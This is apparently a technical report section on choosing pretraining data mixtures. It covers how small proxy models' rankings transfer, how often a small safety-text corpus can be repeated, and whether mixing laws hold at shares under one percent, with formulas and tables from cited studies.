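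How well a small proxy model's ranking of mixtures holds for a larger model depends on the outcome being measured as well as the proxy's size. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models on 55 mixtures of the seven SlimPajama sources, at four sizes from 70 million to 510 million parameters. They checked whether smaller or shorter runs ranked pairs of mixtures in the same order as the largest models did after 25 billion tokens. For the loss on one web source, proxies of every size predicted that order well.

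Belenki and colleagues then set a harder test, in which a proxy had to order each pair correctly on three average losses: on the training sources, on benchmark questions with their answers, and on both together. The 70-million-parameter models did substantially worse on this test, as did any model trained on less than about 3 billion tokens. Some decline is unavoidable when three orderings have to be right instead of one, but the larger proxies did better. The smallest models may have done worse because they had only 2.6 million parameters outside the table that turns tokens into numbers. For their main search, the researchers used 280-million-parameter models trained on 5 billion tokens.

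Their billion-parameter models also show that a mixture can transfer well in loss without producing the most capable model. The mixture tuned for average loss on the training sources gave a perplexity of 8.04, compared with 8.45 for the natural shares, but its average accuracy on ten benchmark tasks was lower. A mixture tuned for both the training sources and benchmark questions scored 38.3% on those tasks, against 37.0% for the natural shares. Among their 510-million-parameter models, accuracy on these tasks had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with average loss on the training sources, compared with 0.84 with loss on benchmark questions.

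### How the learning rate can reverse a comparison

In most of these experiments, every mixture had the same training settings. This looks fair, but developers of large models usually tune the settings to the data they have chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that a proxy should therefore predict which dataset will be best after each has had its own tuning:

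best dataset = the one with the lowest value of (min over settings: validation loss)

The learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step, mattered more than any other setting. Wang and colleagues compared a collection of web text with a version filtered more strictly for repetitive text. A 125-million-parameter model did better on the original at one common learning rate, but better on the stricter version at a slightly higher rate.

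A single training step shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, v the gradient of the validation loss, H the curvature of the validation loss, and η the learning rate. Then

change in validation loss ≈ −η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how well a step that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers it on the validation text. The second corrects for curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate, η. Suppose the change in validation loss, in arbitrary units, is −η + 4η² for dataset A and −0.8η + η² for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.040 and B by 0.0375, but at 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.06 for A.

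Wang and colleagues address this by training the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which makes the first term dominate. They also proved, for a simplified type of model, that a wide enough model trained at a low enough rate will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one.

They tested low learning rates for the proxies on 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning each target model separately for each dataset. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and a larger GPT-2 model was below 0.75. With low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of proxy. Choosing a dataset with standard proxies could raise validation loss by more than 0.25 when only the top few candidates were tried on the large model. That increase is large compared with the differences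 between mixtures in many of the experiments above.

This result makes the earlier correlations look less reassuring. In *RegMix* and *Olmix* the large models all used one learning rate, so the correlations show only that the ranking of mixtures carried over from one fixed setting to another. Part of the contrast may come from the datasets, since some of the 23 were close variants and so harder to rank. Only ten of the 23 varied the mixture of sources, and six of those left one source out of the Pile. The target models had at most one billion parameters, and no run repeated its data.

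Training proxies at a very low learning rate also makes the ranking of mixtures depend mainly on how closely the training text resembles the validation text. This works well for loss, and in these tests it improved the rankings for benchmark scores too, but it makes the choice of validation text even more important.

### Why the optimum can move

Even with perfect tuning, there is reason to expect the best shares to change with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang, in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium on mathematics, and 4.3 times as much on knowledge text. The gains from extra size therefore continued for longer on knowledge than on mathematics.

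Their law allows for such differences. Like Ye and colleagues, they describe the text as a blend of hidden sources. If hᵢ is the share of hidden source i and M the number of parameters, then

loss = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (hᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

The exponent βᵢ sets how fast the loss from source i falls as the model grows. In the simplest case there are two sources with shares r and 1 − r and the same α. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

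r / (1 − r) = constant × M^((β₂ − β₁)/(1 + α))

If β₁ equals β₂, the best mixture is the same at every model size. Otherwise, as the model grows, the best mixture includes more of the source with the smaller β, whose loss falls more slowly with size. For example, suppose α is 0.5, β₂ exceeds β₁ by 0.1, and the best share for source 1 is 20% in the small model. In a model 100 times larger, its best share would be about 25%.

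When fitted to real runs, Li, Gu and Zhang's law predicts that the best share of knowledge text rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. They did not run a separate search at each size to check these trends. They did test the law's mixtures in midtraining on their 55-billion-parameter model, which uses eight times as many parameters per token as the largest model in the fit. The table gives weighted benchmark scores for four goals.

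| Source of the mixture | Balanced | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made mixture | 0.496 | – | – | – |
| Best mixture for small models, unchanged | 0.514 | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.551 |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Better of the two laws of Shukor and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.559 |
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 | 0.497 | 0.528 | 0.565 |

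For the balanced goal, the small model's best mixture, used unchanged, beat the best hand-made mixture by half as much as the capacity-aware law did. The researchers had picked the hand-made mixture by trying many recipes on the target model itself. So a small model's best mixture can be useful for a large model even if it isn't the best one for it. Ignoring model size reduced performance most when the goal was mathematics.

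Training length can move the optimum in a similar way. Kang, Sun and colleagues built AutoScale, another method for choosing mixtures, on the premise that the best shares depend on scale. In the version that Chen and colleagues adapted for *Olmix*, the number of training tokens R appears directly in the formula:

predicted outcome = c + Σⱼ (R × (Aⱼ + pⱼ))^(−αⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of source j, and Aⱼ acts like a head start the model has even when that share is zero. If all the exponents αⱼ are equal, R multiplies the whole sum, so it doesn't affect the best mixture. If they differ, a longer run favours the sources with smaller exponents, because their returns diminish more slowly. The best mixture after 3 billion tokens may therefore not be the best after 100 billion.

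### Predicting where it will go

With a law that includes model size and training length, developers can fit the coefficients on small runs, insert the target model's size and number of tokens, and solve for the best shares again. They can't use the additive law of Shukor and colleagues this way, because its optimum is the same at every scale.

Dai and Zheng's theory predicts that the best mixture shifts with scale because model size and token count reduce different sources of error. A larger model reduces the error from limited capacity, so the error from too few examples matters more and the best mixture shifts towards sources that are harder to learn. More tokens reduce the error from too few examples, and the best mixture shifts back towards the target text. When model size and token count grow together, the two shifts partly offset each other.

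In both of their extrapolation tests, Dai and Zheng calculated two mixtures from the same fitted coefficients, one for the scale of the small runs and one for the target scale. Any difference between the two mixtures comes only from the change of scale. In both tests, the mixture calculated for the target scale gave the lower loss at that scale.

These results are good evidence that the shift is real and partly predictable. But the targets were only about 3.5 and 8 times larger than the small models, and developers often want to extrapolate much further. In both tests, the target also had fewer tokens per parameter than the small runs (about 23 instead of 40, and 30 instead of 82). Neither test covered the opposite case, where a developer plans an unusually long run for the target's size and needs the law to extrapolate to more tokens per parameter.

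### When a proxy can be trusted for loss

Proxy models are most reliable for ruling out bad mixtures. A proxy with about 15 million parameters, trained on a few billion tokens, seems to be enough for this if the outcome is a single loss or a broad average. If several losses matter, the developer should check whether each one transfers to the larger model, and may need proxies with hundreds of millions of parameters. Training the proxy and the target on a similar number of tokens per parameter removes one possible cause of a shift in the best mixture.

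The proxies also need suitable learning rates, either tuned for each mixture or set very low. The data must also affect both models in the same way. The comparison can be misleading if the proxy trains on a source once but the target repeats it many times, a problem that *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines. A very small source may have little effect until it reaches a threshold, and that threshold could depend on model size.

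Choosing between good mixtures takes more evidence. A developer can run the sweep at two proxy sizes, as far apart as the budget allows, and see whether the best shares change. Li, Gu and Zhang compared five ways of dividing a fixed budget between model sizes, and their law predicted best when they gave priority to the smallest and largest sizes. If the best shares stay the same, the developer has some reason to use them for the target model. If they change steadily with size, a law that includes model size can estimate the best shares for the target.

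If the leading mixtures perform too similarly to rank, the developer can train a few of them at an intermediate size before choosing one. All of this applies to loss and, with less certainty, to benchmark scores. A model's dispositions may not transfer from small models to large ones in the same way.

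## How often can a small corpus be repeated when its share is raised?

In a long training run, the model soon gets through a small collection of safety text and starts seeing the same documents again. The number of passes that still help depends heavily on whether the rest of the mixture is also repeated.

### When the whole corpus repeats

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. Their results led to a common rule of thumb that about four passes over a text work almost as well as the same amount of new text. In one comparison, models with 8.7 billion parameters trained on either 178 billion different tokens or 44 billion tokens seen four times. Repetition raised the validation loss by only 0.5%. Up to four passes also made no difference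 to scores on practical tasks.

To describe longer repetition, they replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with a smaller, effective count. With N unique tokens and k passes,

effective tokens = N × [1 + d × (1 − exp(−(k − 1)/d))]

The constant d sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. They estimated d at about 15 from their fit, which makes each pass worth about 94% as much as the one before. The table shows how these losses add up.

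| Passes | Worth in passes over fresh text | Value of one more pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 37% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.1% |

In the formula, repeated text never counts for more than 1 + d, or 16, passes of fresh text, however often it repeats. The formula doesn't allow for repetition raising the loss, although in some runs with 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through training.

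These runs repeated the entire training set. A developer with a small safety corpus would repeat only that corpus and mix it with web text that isn't repeated.

### Repeating one source among fresh text

Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied this second case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 runs and models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiment, they mixed English web text, which never repeated, with a fixed collection of 50 million to 1 billion German tokens, and varied the German share. They found the same patterns with French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

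The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The researchers attribute this tolerance for repetition to the steady supply of fresh text, which keeps the model from overfitting the scarce documents. Beyond the best number of passes, the loss on held-out German text began to rise. Because the number of passes determined when this happened, the same share could be safe for a large collection and harmful for a small one.

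The number of passes therefore transfers better than the share from a small run to a large one. With 50 million German tokens, the best German share was 9.5% for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for the model with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text. Using the 9.5% share for the larger model would have meant about 100 passes.

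Larger models overfitted sooner. With 100 million German tokens at a 20% share, the larger models' loss eventually rose, while the smallest models were levelling off or still improving. But before it rose, the larger models' loss had fallen below that of the smaller models, so scarce text was not a reason to choose a smaller model.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, tests shares closer to those a safety team would use. The researchers mixed 300 million tokens of chemistry, music or mathematical proofs into a 200-billion-token run of a one-billion-parameter model, at shares of 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The 5% share required 33 passes over the specialised text. They then fine-tuned each model on the same text and stopped when the held-out loss no longer improved.

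Early exposure lowered the final loss in all three subjects, by 0.8% to 2.0%. A 2% share, or about 13 passes, also raised accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 6 percentage points. During fine-tuning on the specialised text alone, held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. But a model pretrained on 33 passes of the music data overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on it before. The best share was smaller for longer runs, and very small collections worked better when they were added later in pretraining.

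### What another pass is worth

Sedova and colleagues also fitted a law that predicts the loss on the scarce text. It applies the formula for repeated text to the scarce source alone and counts every token of fresh text in full. If p is the share of the scarce source and T the total number of training tokens,

D = (1 − p)T + τ × N × [1 + d × (1 − exp(−(k − 1)/d))]

loss = E + A/D^α + γp

The coefficient τ measures how much a new token of scarce text helps a model predict more text of that kind, relative to a token of general text. The last term adjusts the loss in proportion to the share. Each pass over the scarce text adds a fixed fraction of what the previous pass added, so the bracket levels off at 1 + d. The term for general text never levels off, so under the law, a model can keep improving after more passes over the scarce text add little.

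The formula for D also indicates when to stop. Moving one token of the run from general to scarce text adds τ × exp(−(k − 1)/d) to D and removes 1. Without the γp term, the best number of passes is the point where these are equal:

k = 1 + d × ln τ

With invented values of d = 15 and τ = 3, that is about 17 passes. The result doesn't include the corpus size or the run length, although the γp term makes the best number of passes depend on both.

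The researchers first tested the law on longer training at the same model size. They fitted it to the first half of each run and predicted the second half. R², weighted towards runs with heavy repetition, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the four kinds of data, compared with 0.14 to 0.78 for a version that treated repeated tokens as new. For German, the full law's recommended share was typically off by about 17%, while the simpler version's was off by a factor of four.

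Predictions for a larger model were less reliable. The researchers fitted a version of the law that includes model size to all but the largest model, then used it to predict the largest model's losses. The last column below gives the fraction of training a developer would have saved by using the actual best share instead of the one the law recommended.

| Scarce text | R² of the law | R² if repeated tokens count as new | Training wasted |
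|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.65 | 0.59 | 58% |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.71 | 24% |
| French | 0.93 | 0.87 | at least 94% |
| Swahili | 0.69 | 0.65 | at least 94% |

The French and Swahili figures may overstate the waste, because the law recommended shares outside the tested range and the researchers scored any such recommendation as a total waste. But even a waste of 58% means a run with the best share would have reached the same loss in less than half the training. The law is a reasonable guide to extending a run at one model size, but for a larger model the share it recommends is better treated as a starting point for a few test runs.

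The number of repetitions need not be exact. In an experiment with two scarce sources, a wide range of repetition counts gave a loss at least as low as the best count would have reached with 10% less computation.

### Why a short proxy run chooses the wrong share

Proxy runs are short, so they hardly repeat a small corpus. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou and colleagues measured how much this can mislead a developer. They mixed 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the Wikipedia share that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles.

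For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best share was 15%, or about five passes over the articles. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best share was 100%, because even then the model would see each article only twice. That share was 85 percentage points too high for the full run, where it would have meant 32 passes over the articles and no web text.

The remedy is to shrink the corpus along with the run. If the proxy run is S times shorter than the target run, the developer keeps only 1/S of the scarce documents, and the number of passes stays the same:

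k = p × (T/S) / (N/S) = p × T / N

When the short run used one-sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, it gave a best share of 5%, which reduced the error from 0.85 to 0.10. Each such run used about 6% of the target run's tokens. Without this correction, extrapolating from runs of two lengths gave a similar error of 0.09 but used 19% of the target run's tokens. Extrapolating from four lengths reduced the error to 0.01, but the proxy runs for each mixture then used 94% of the target run's tokens.

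An error of 0.10 is a large improvement, but the recommended share was still only a third of the right one. The sweep also used steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse for a source that will make up 1% of the mixture or less. The proxies had as many parameters as the target, so the experiment shows how to use shorter proxy runs but doesn't show how to use smaller proxy models.

The remedy failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Its error was 0.55 with the reduced corpus and 0.25 without it. This model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and the reduced corpus left it with too few different articles to learn from.

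### An example with 50 million tokens

Suppose a developer has 50 million unique tokens of safety text and plans a run of 500 billion tokens. Each proxy run uses 3 billion tokens.

| Run | Share | Safety tokens seen | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1% | 5 billion | 50 million | 100 |
| Target | 0.2% | 1 billion | 50 million | 20 |
| Proxy with the full corpus | 1% | 30 million | 50 million | 0.6 |
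| Proxy with a reduced corpus | 1% | 30 million | 0.3 million | 100 |
| Proxy with a reduced corpus | 0.2% | 6 million | 0.3 million | 20 |

If 20 passes is the ceiling, the safety share in the target run can't exceed 0.2%. A proxy run that draws on the full safety corpus could not reveal this limit. Even at a 1% share, it would not complete one pass, so the extra safety text would look as useful as new text.

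Cutting the corpus to 0.3 million tokens restores the right number of passes at every share, but it leaves only about 400 documents of the average length that Tice and colleagues generated for *Alignment Pretraining*. A sample that small could miss whole kinds of situation that the full collection covers. The smallest Wikipedia sample in *Repetition Mismatch* had about 7 million tokens, and even that was too little for the smallest model. The developer would need proxy runs of 70 billion tokens to keep 7 million unique tokens of safety text at the right number of passes.

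### Different texts and model sizes

The ceiling can be lower than 15 to 20 passes. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text between one and seven times among fresh web text. Five or six passes worked best for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text.

Text with a lower loss could be repeated more often, with a correlation of −0.94 between the lowest loss and the best number of repetitions. The researchers explain this with a simplified model of learning. Another pass teaches the language model more of the text's content but also makes it fit more of the text's random detail, and predictable text has less random detail. If synthetic alignment documents are easy to predict, they could therefore be repeated more often than most text. However, the correlation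 is based on only four kinds of text.

Scarcity of the text may explain some of the gap between these counts and Apple's. The unique text in these runs equaled 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens, while the 50 million German tokens were about 0.1% of the longest run that used them. In Apple's experiment with two scarce sources, the best count was about 30 when the sources had 120 million unique tokens combined, and below seven when they had 3 billion. Part of that difference arises because the largest share tested, 60% of a 30-billion-token run, allowed only six passes over the larger collections. Li and colleagues found that the amount of unique text made almost no difference within the range they tested. A typical safety corpus is about as scarce as the German text, so the higher counts seem the better guide, but the two studies don't agree on whether scarcity matters.

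They also seem to disagree about model size. When Li and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, larger models did best with fewer passes, as at Apple. When they instead used the same number of tokens per parameter, the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. The second comparison is closer to practice, because developers usually train larger models on more tokens. It suggests that a number of passes that causes no overfitting in a proxy is also safe in a larger model with the same number of tokens per parameter.

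*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) shows that the best number of passes over a scarce source can fall when a larger model gets no extra text. The scarce source had 100 million tokens and stayed at 80% of the mixture, so more passes meant a longer run. On a collection of formal mathematics and code, the best number of passes tested was 16 for a model with 50 million parameters and 8 for one with 80 million. With 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 passes, in all twelve paired comparisons, and took half as much training.

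To avoid testing all seven repetition counts on the large model, the researchers fitted a trend for each count across three small model sizes and kept the three most promising. For both biomedical papers and court decisions, those three included the count that performed best at 520 million parameters. They estimate that this takes about a third of the computation needed to test all seven at that size. A developer could use the same procedure for safety text, but the counts themselves probably wouldn't carry over, because an 80% share leaves little fresh text to prevent overfitting.

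Li and colleagues found that the model tolerated fewer passes when the learning rate began to fall earlier in the run. Developers usually lower the learning rate during midtraining, so a model might tolerate fewer passes over a small safety corpus then than during the main part of pretraining.

When the researchers kept the share of mathematics fixed and replaced unique documents with repeated ones, the loss on scientific preprints and news hardly changed. The main risk of repeating a small corpus, apart from the harm of displacing other text, is therefore that the repeated text stops being useful.

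### Building the limit into the search

A developer can also set the maximum number of passes in advance, as *Olmix* does by capping each source's share. Chen and colleagues used a limit of four passes and compared applying the cap to the proxy mixtures, to the final search, and to both. The scores are for one-billion-parameter models, in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Where the cap applies | Most passes in the chosen mixture | Score |
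|---|---|---|
| Proxy mixtures only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Final search only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

Capping only the final search worked best. The researchers think capped proxies cover too narrow a range of mixtures for the regression to learn from. The proxies can therefore include shares of safety text well above the permitted maximum, as long as the final search excludes them.

The cap also affects the shares of other sources. As Chen and colleagues relaxed it from two passes to no limit, the recommended share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share about literature fell. Under the tighter caps, some of the literature had been included only because the mixture could not include more software. A large share in a capped mixture is therefore not always a sign that the source is valuable.

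In the example with 50 million tokens, a limit of four passes would cap safety text at 0.04%. This cap is cruder than the effective-data formula, because every pass up to the limit counts as fully useful and no more are allowed after that. But it needs no extra runs, and each source can have its own limit.

### Enlarging the corpus

If the limit on passes keeps the share too low, the developer can look for more text, for example by accepting documents that match the purpose less closely. Sedova and colleagues tested this with web pages ranked by quality. After 30 billion training tokens, the top 1% of pages, with 26 million tokens, gave a loss of 2.80 at its best share. A much larger collection from the next 9% gave 2.33. When they cut each collection to the same size, stricter selection always gave a lower loss, so the broader collection did better only because it had more text. A safety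 team with a few thousand carefully checked documents might likewise gain from adding a larger set of less polished ones.

A developer can also reduce repetition by having a language model rewrite the documents. Sedova and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers rephrased web pages or generated synthetic textbooks instead of repeating scarce text. If a developer added nine rewrites of each safety document to the corpus, 50 million tokens would become 500 million. A 1% share of the 500-billion-token run would then take 10 passes instead of 100.

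But the ten versions have the same content, so they are worth less than ten independent documents. Li and colleagues cite evidence that text with the same meaning in different words can also cause overfitting. The useful number of unique tokens is therefore between 50 million and 500 million, and a developer would have to measure it. Rewrites that change the situation as well as the wording, for example by moving a story about an honest assistant from a hospital to a bank, should be closer to new documents.

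### Does the same limit apply to behaviour?

These ceilings are all based on held-out loss, with some checks on tests of ability. None of the studies measured how repetition affects a model's tendency to behave well or badly.

The right number of passes for behaviour could be higher or lower. A model that overfits gets better at predicting the documents it has seen and worse at predicting similar ones. It might still have learned their general lesson, in which case further passes could strengthen the behaviour even as the held-out loss rises. Or it might connect the good behaviour only with the wording of a few familiar stories, and act differently in new situations. In at least one case, repetition helped a model's performance more than the usual advice would suggest. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repetition substantially improved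 results on practical tasks in *supervised fine-tuning* on long written chains of reasoning. That experiment concerned ability, though, and a later stage of training.

A direct test would keep the share constant and change only the number of unique documents. The midtraining run of Tice and colleagues included 500 million synthetic tokens. A developer could repeat it with 50 million unique tokens seen ten times, and again with 5 million seen a hundred times, then compare the models on scenarios unlike those in the documents. If a hundred passes over the smallest set changed behaviour as much as one pass over the full set, the 0.2% cap in the example would be too strict. If even ten passes had a weaker effect, developers would need more varied documents before a higher share could help.

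## Do the fitted laws hold when a source is under one percent of the mixture?

A developer with a small safety corpus may have to keep its share well below 1% of a large run to avoid repeating the data too often. Most mixing laws come from experiments with far larger shares. In the experiments that Ye and colleagues used to choose their formula, the smallest share above zero was 12.5%, so the predicted loss between zero and 12.5% depends on that choice of formula.

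### Two curves that differ only at small shares

An earlier example used the curve loss = 2.0 + 1.5 exp(−3r), where r is the source's share. The power law loss = 1.11 + 0.936 r^(−0.385) gives almost the same losses at the larger shares:

| Share | Exponential curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 25% | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 3.38 |
| 2% | 3.41 | 5.33 |
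| 0.5% | 3.48 | 8.31 |
| 0 | 3.50 | infinite |

The curves differ by almost 5 at a share of 0.5%, but by less than 0.003 at 25%, 50% and 75%, so they would be hard to tell apart in a sweep that only covered those three shares.

The power law is clearly wrong at the bottom of the table, where it predicts a loss of 8.3. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.8, so a loss of 8.3 would mean that the model had learned very little of use from the other 99.5% of the training text. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason. But many curves besides the exponential predict a finite loss when the source's share is zero, so ruling out the power law does not confirm the exponential.

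*D-CPT Law* (2024), which proposes a formula for continued pretraining, adds a small constant to keep the predicted loss stable when the share is near zero. A sweep over large shares can't determine such a constant. If r + ε replaces r in the power law above, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes the predicted loss at a share of 25% by about 0.002, but raises the predicted loss at zero from 14.5 to 33.6.

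In a comparison on 200-million-parameter models, the additive law of Shukor and colleagues predicted new mixtures more accurately than BiMix, which ignores the shares of other sources. The additive law also stays finite when a share is zero, because the other sources still contribute to its sum. But it has a similar weakness at small shares, because each source enters the sum as C·r^γ and the exponent γ largely determines the effect of a small dose. A share of 0.5% adds 7% as much to the sum as a share of 100% if γ is 0.5, but only 0.0025% as much if γ is 2. A small error in an exponent fitted to shares above 10% can therefore cause a large error in the predicted effect of the first 0.5%.

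### Is the predicted change large enough to measure?

Under the exponential curve, raising a source from 0% to 0.5% of the mixture lowers the loss on that source by 0.022. Whether a developer could detect this drop depends on how much the loss varies between runs that differ only by chance.

Published estimates of this variation range widely. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across random seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for 300-million-parameter models trained on only 200 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003 for several runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each repeated on three different samples of a billion tokens.

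The difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as noisy as one run. The predicted change of 0.022 is about six times that noise if the standard deviation of one run is 0.0027, but about twice that noise if it is 0.008. A developer could probably detect that the source had some effect. Measuring the shape of the curve would be harder, because the predicted difference between 0.25% and 0.5% is only 0.011. These standard deviations are for loss on broad validation text, and loss on a narrow source may vary more.

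If the source has a validation weight of 1%, the predicted change in the overall loss is only 0.0002, which equals the smallest standard deviation above. The exponential law's error is also a problem, because it averaged 0.037 for code on held-out mixtures, more than the whole predicted effect of a 0.5% dose.

The loss on other text may not respond smoothly to a small source either. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much the loss on clean text rose. The increase was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a was not a whole number.

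That result is surprising because a smooth response should give an exponent of 2. Corrupted text would shift the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss on clean text is flat at its minimum, a small shift would raise it in proportion to ε². The researchers proved this for smooth losses and showed that the exponent can be fractional when rare examples carry much of the information in the data.

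Extrapolations to small doses depend heavily on the exponent a. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the damage a hundredfold if a were 2, but only about threefold if a were 0.5. In the experiments, a also changed with model size and training length. These exponents don't apply directly to safety text, because it isn't corrupted text, but they show that a smooth formula that fits well elsewhere can still mispredict how a model responds near zero.

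### A source that has no effect until it passes a threshold

A source can also have almost no effect until its share reaches a critical level, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They generated biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They varied the order and wording of a biography's sentences each time it appeared in training. The rest of the mixture was educational web text.

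The researchers tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about where a person was born, and checking whether it completed the sentence correctly. The birthplaces are random, so a model can only get them right by memorising them or by guessing, and guessing scores about 0.4%.

The table shows results for models with 70 million parameters, trained for 32 billion tokens on mixtures with 320,000 biographies. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

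| Share of biographies | Facts recalled | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

The change was even sharper in a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. It recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Similar thresholds appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in validation loss as well as recall.

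Longer training didn't remove the threshold. When the researchers extended the smaller model's run to 512 billion tokens at a share of 20%, the model saw each biography about 3,000 times but still recalled almost nothing.

They also tested extrapolation directly. They fitted curves to the training time needed to recall 40% of the facts, using only shares of 30% or more, and then predicted the time needed at a share of 25%. The model took more than twice as long as an exponential curve predicted, and 2.9 times as long as a power law predicted.

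### Why limited capacity creates a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as a knapsack with limited room. A well-trained model stores whatever reduces its overall loss most per unit of capacity. Learning the common patterns in web text reduces the loss a lot, and learning rarer ones reduces it less. The model starts storing the biographies only when a biographical fact would reduce the loss more than the next web pattern would for the same capacity.

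Let r be the share of biographies, p the frequency of each fact within them, and M the model's capacity. Suppose the loss on web text follows the usual power law, C + A/M^α. One more unit of capacity lowers the overall loss by r·p if the model spends it on biographies, and by (1 − r)·αA/M^(α+1) if the model spends it on web text. The model therefore starts to learn the biographies when

r·p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

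All the facts are equally frequent in this experiment, so they all become worth learning at about the same point. When r is small, the critical share is approximately

critical r ≈ αA / (p × M^(α+1))

The critical share is lower for larger models and for sources that repeat each fact more often. The formula doesn't include training length because the theory describes a model that has trained long enough to use its capacity optimally.

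Sources also compete for capacity in Dai and Zheng's theory, but it predicts a gradual change, because each source has some common skills that a model can learn even when the source is small. Gu and colleagues likewise expect the threshold to be less visible for a varied source such as Wikipedia, although each fact would still have its own threshold.

One experiment used a source that made up only 1% of the mixture. It had 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, and some groups appeared far more often than others. The critical frequency, below which recall fell under 80%, was proportional to 1/M^1.152, where M is model size. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how the loss on web text fell with model size. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer, compared with a prediction of 19.

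So a 1% share doesn't prevent learning. The critical shares of 25% to 40% in the main experiments reflect small models and a very large number of equally rare facts. Simple procedures can have a far lower threshold. In another experiment, the researchers added examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical text. A 70-million-parameter model learned to answer 60% of new questions after fewer than 3,500 different examples, though these made up less than 0.01% of its training text.

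Alignment documents could resemble either case. Thousands of stories about honest AI systems repeat one general lesson, which probably takes little capacity to learn. The detailed provisions of a developer's policy are more like biographical facts, and a model might learn the lesson without learning the provisions. A small proxy model could miss provisions that the target model would learn, so a sweep might wrongly suggest that the documents have no effect.

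### Fewer facts or shorter text

The formula for the critical share suggests two remedies, both of which raise p, the frequency of each fact.

The first is to discard part of the source and repeat the remainder more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and a 20% share of biographies:

| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 1.28 million (all) | 0.4% |
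| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Keeping 720,000 biographies worked well but keeping 800,000 hardly worked at all, so a developer would want to stay well below the threshold. Increasing the share instead worked less well for this model. With all the biographies and a 30% share, recall stayed near zero and average accuracy on five general tasks fell by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points with 720,000 biographies and a 20% share.

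The second remedy is to state the facts more briefly. The researchers took Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, along with ten paraphrases of each, and added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the total share of this data at 10% of the mixture. When the entries amounted to 10% of the original biographies' length, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned about four times as many facts as it did without the entries. At 30%, it learned about 20 times as many.

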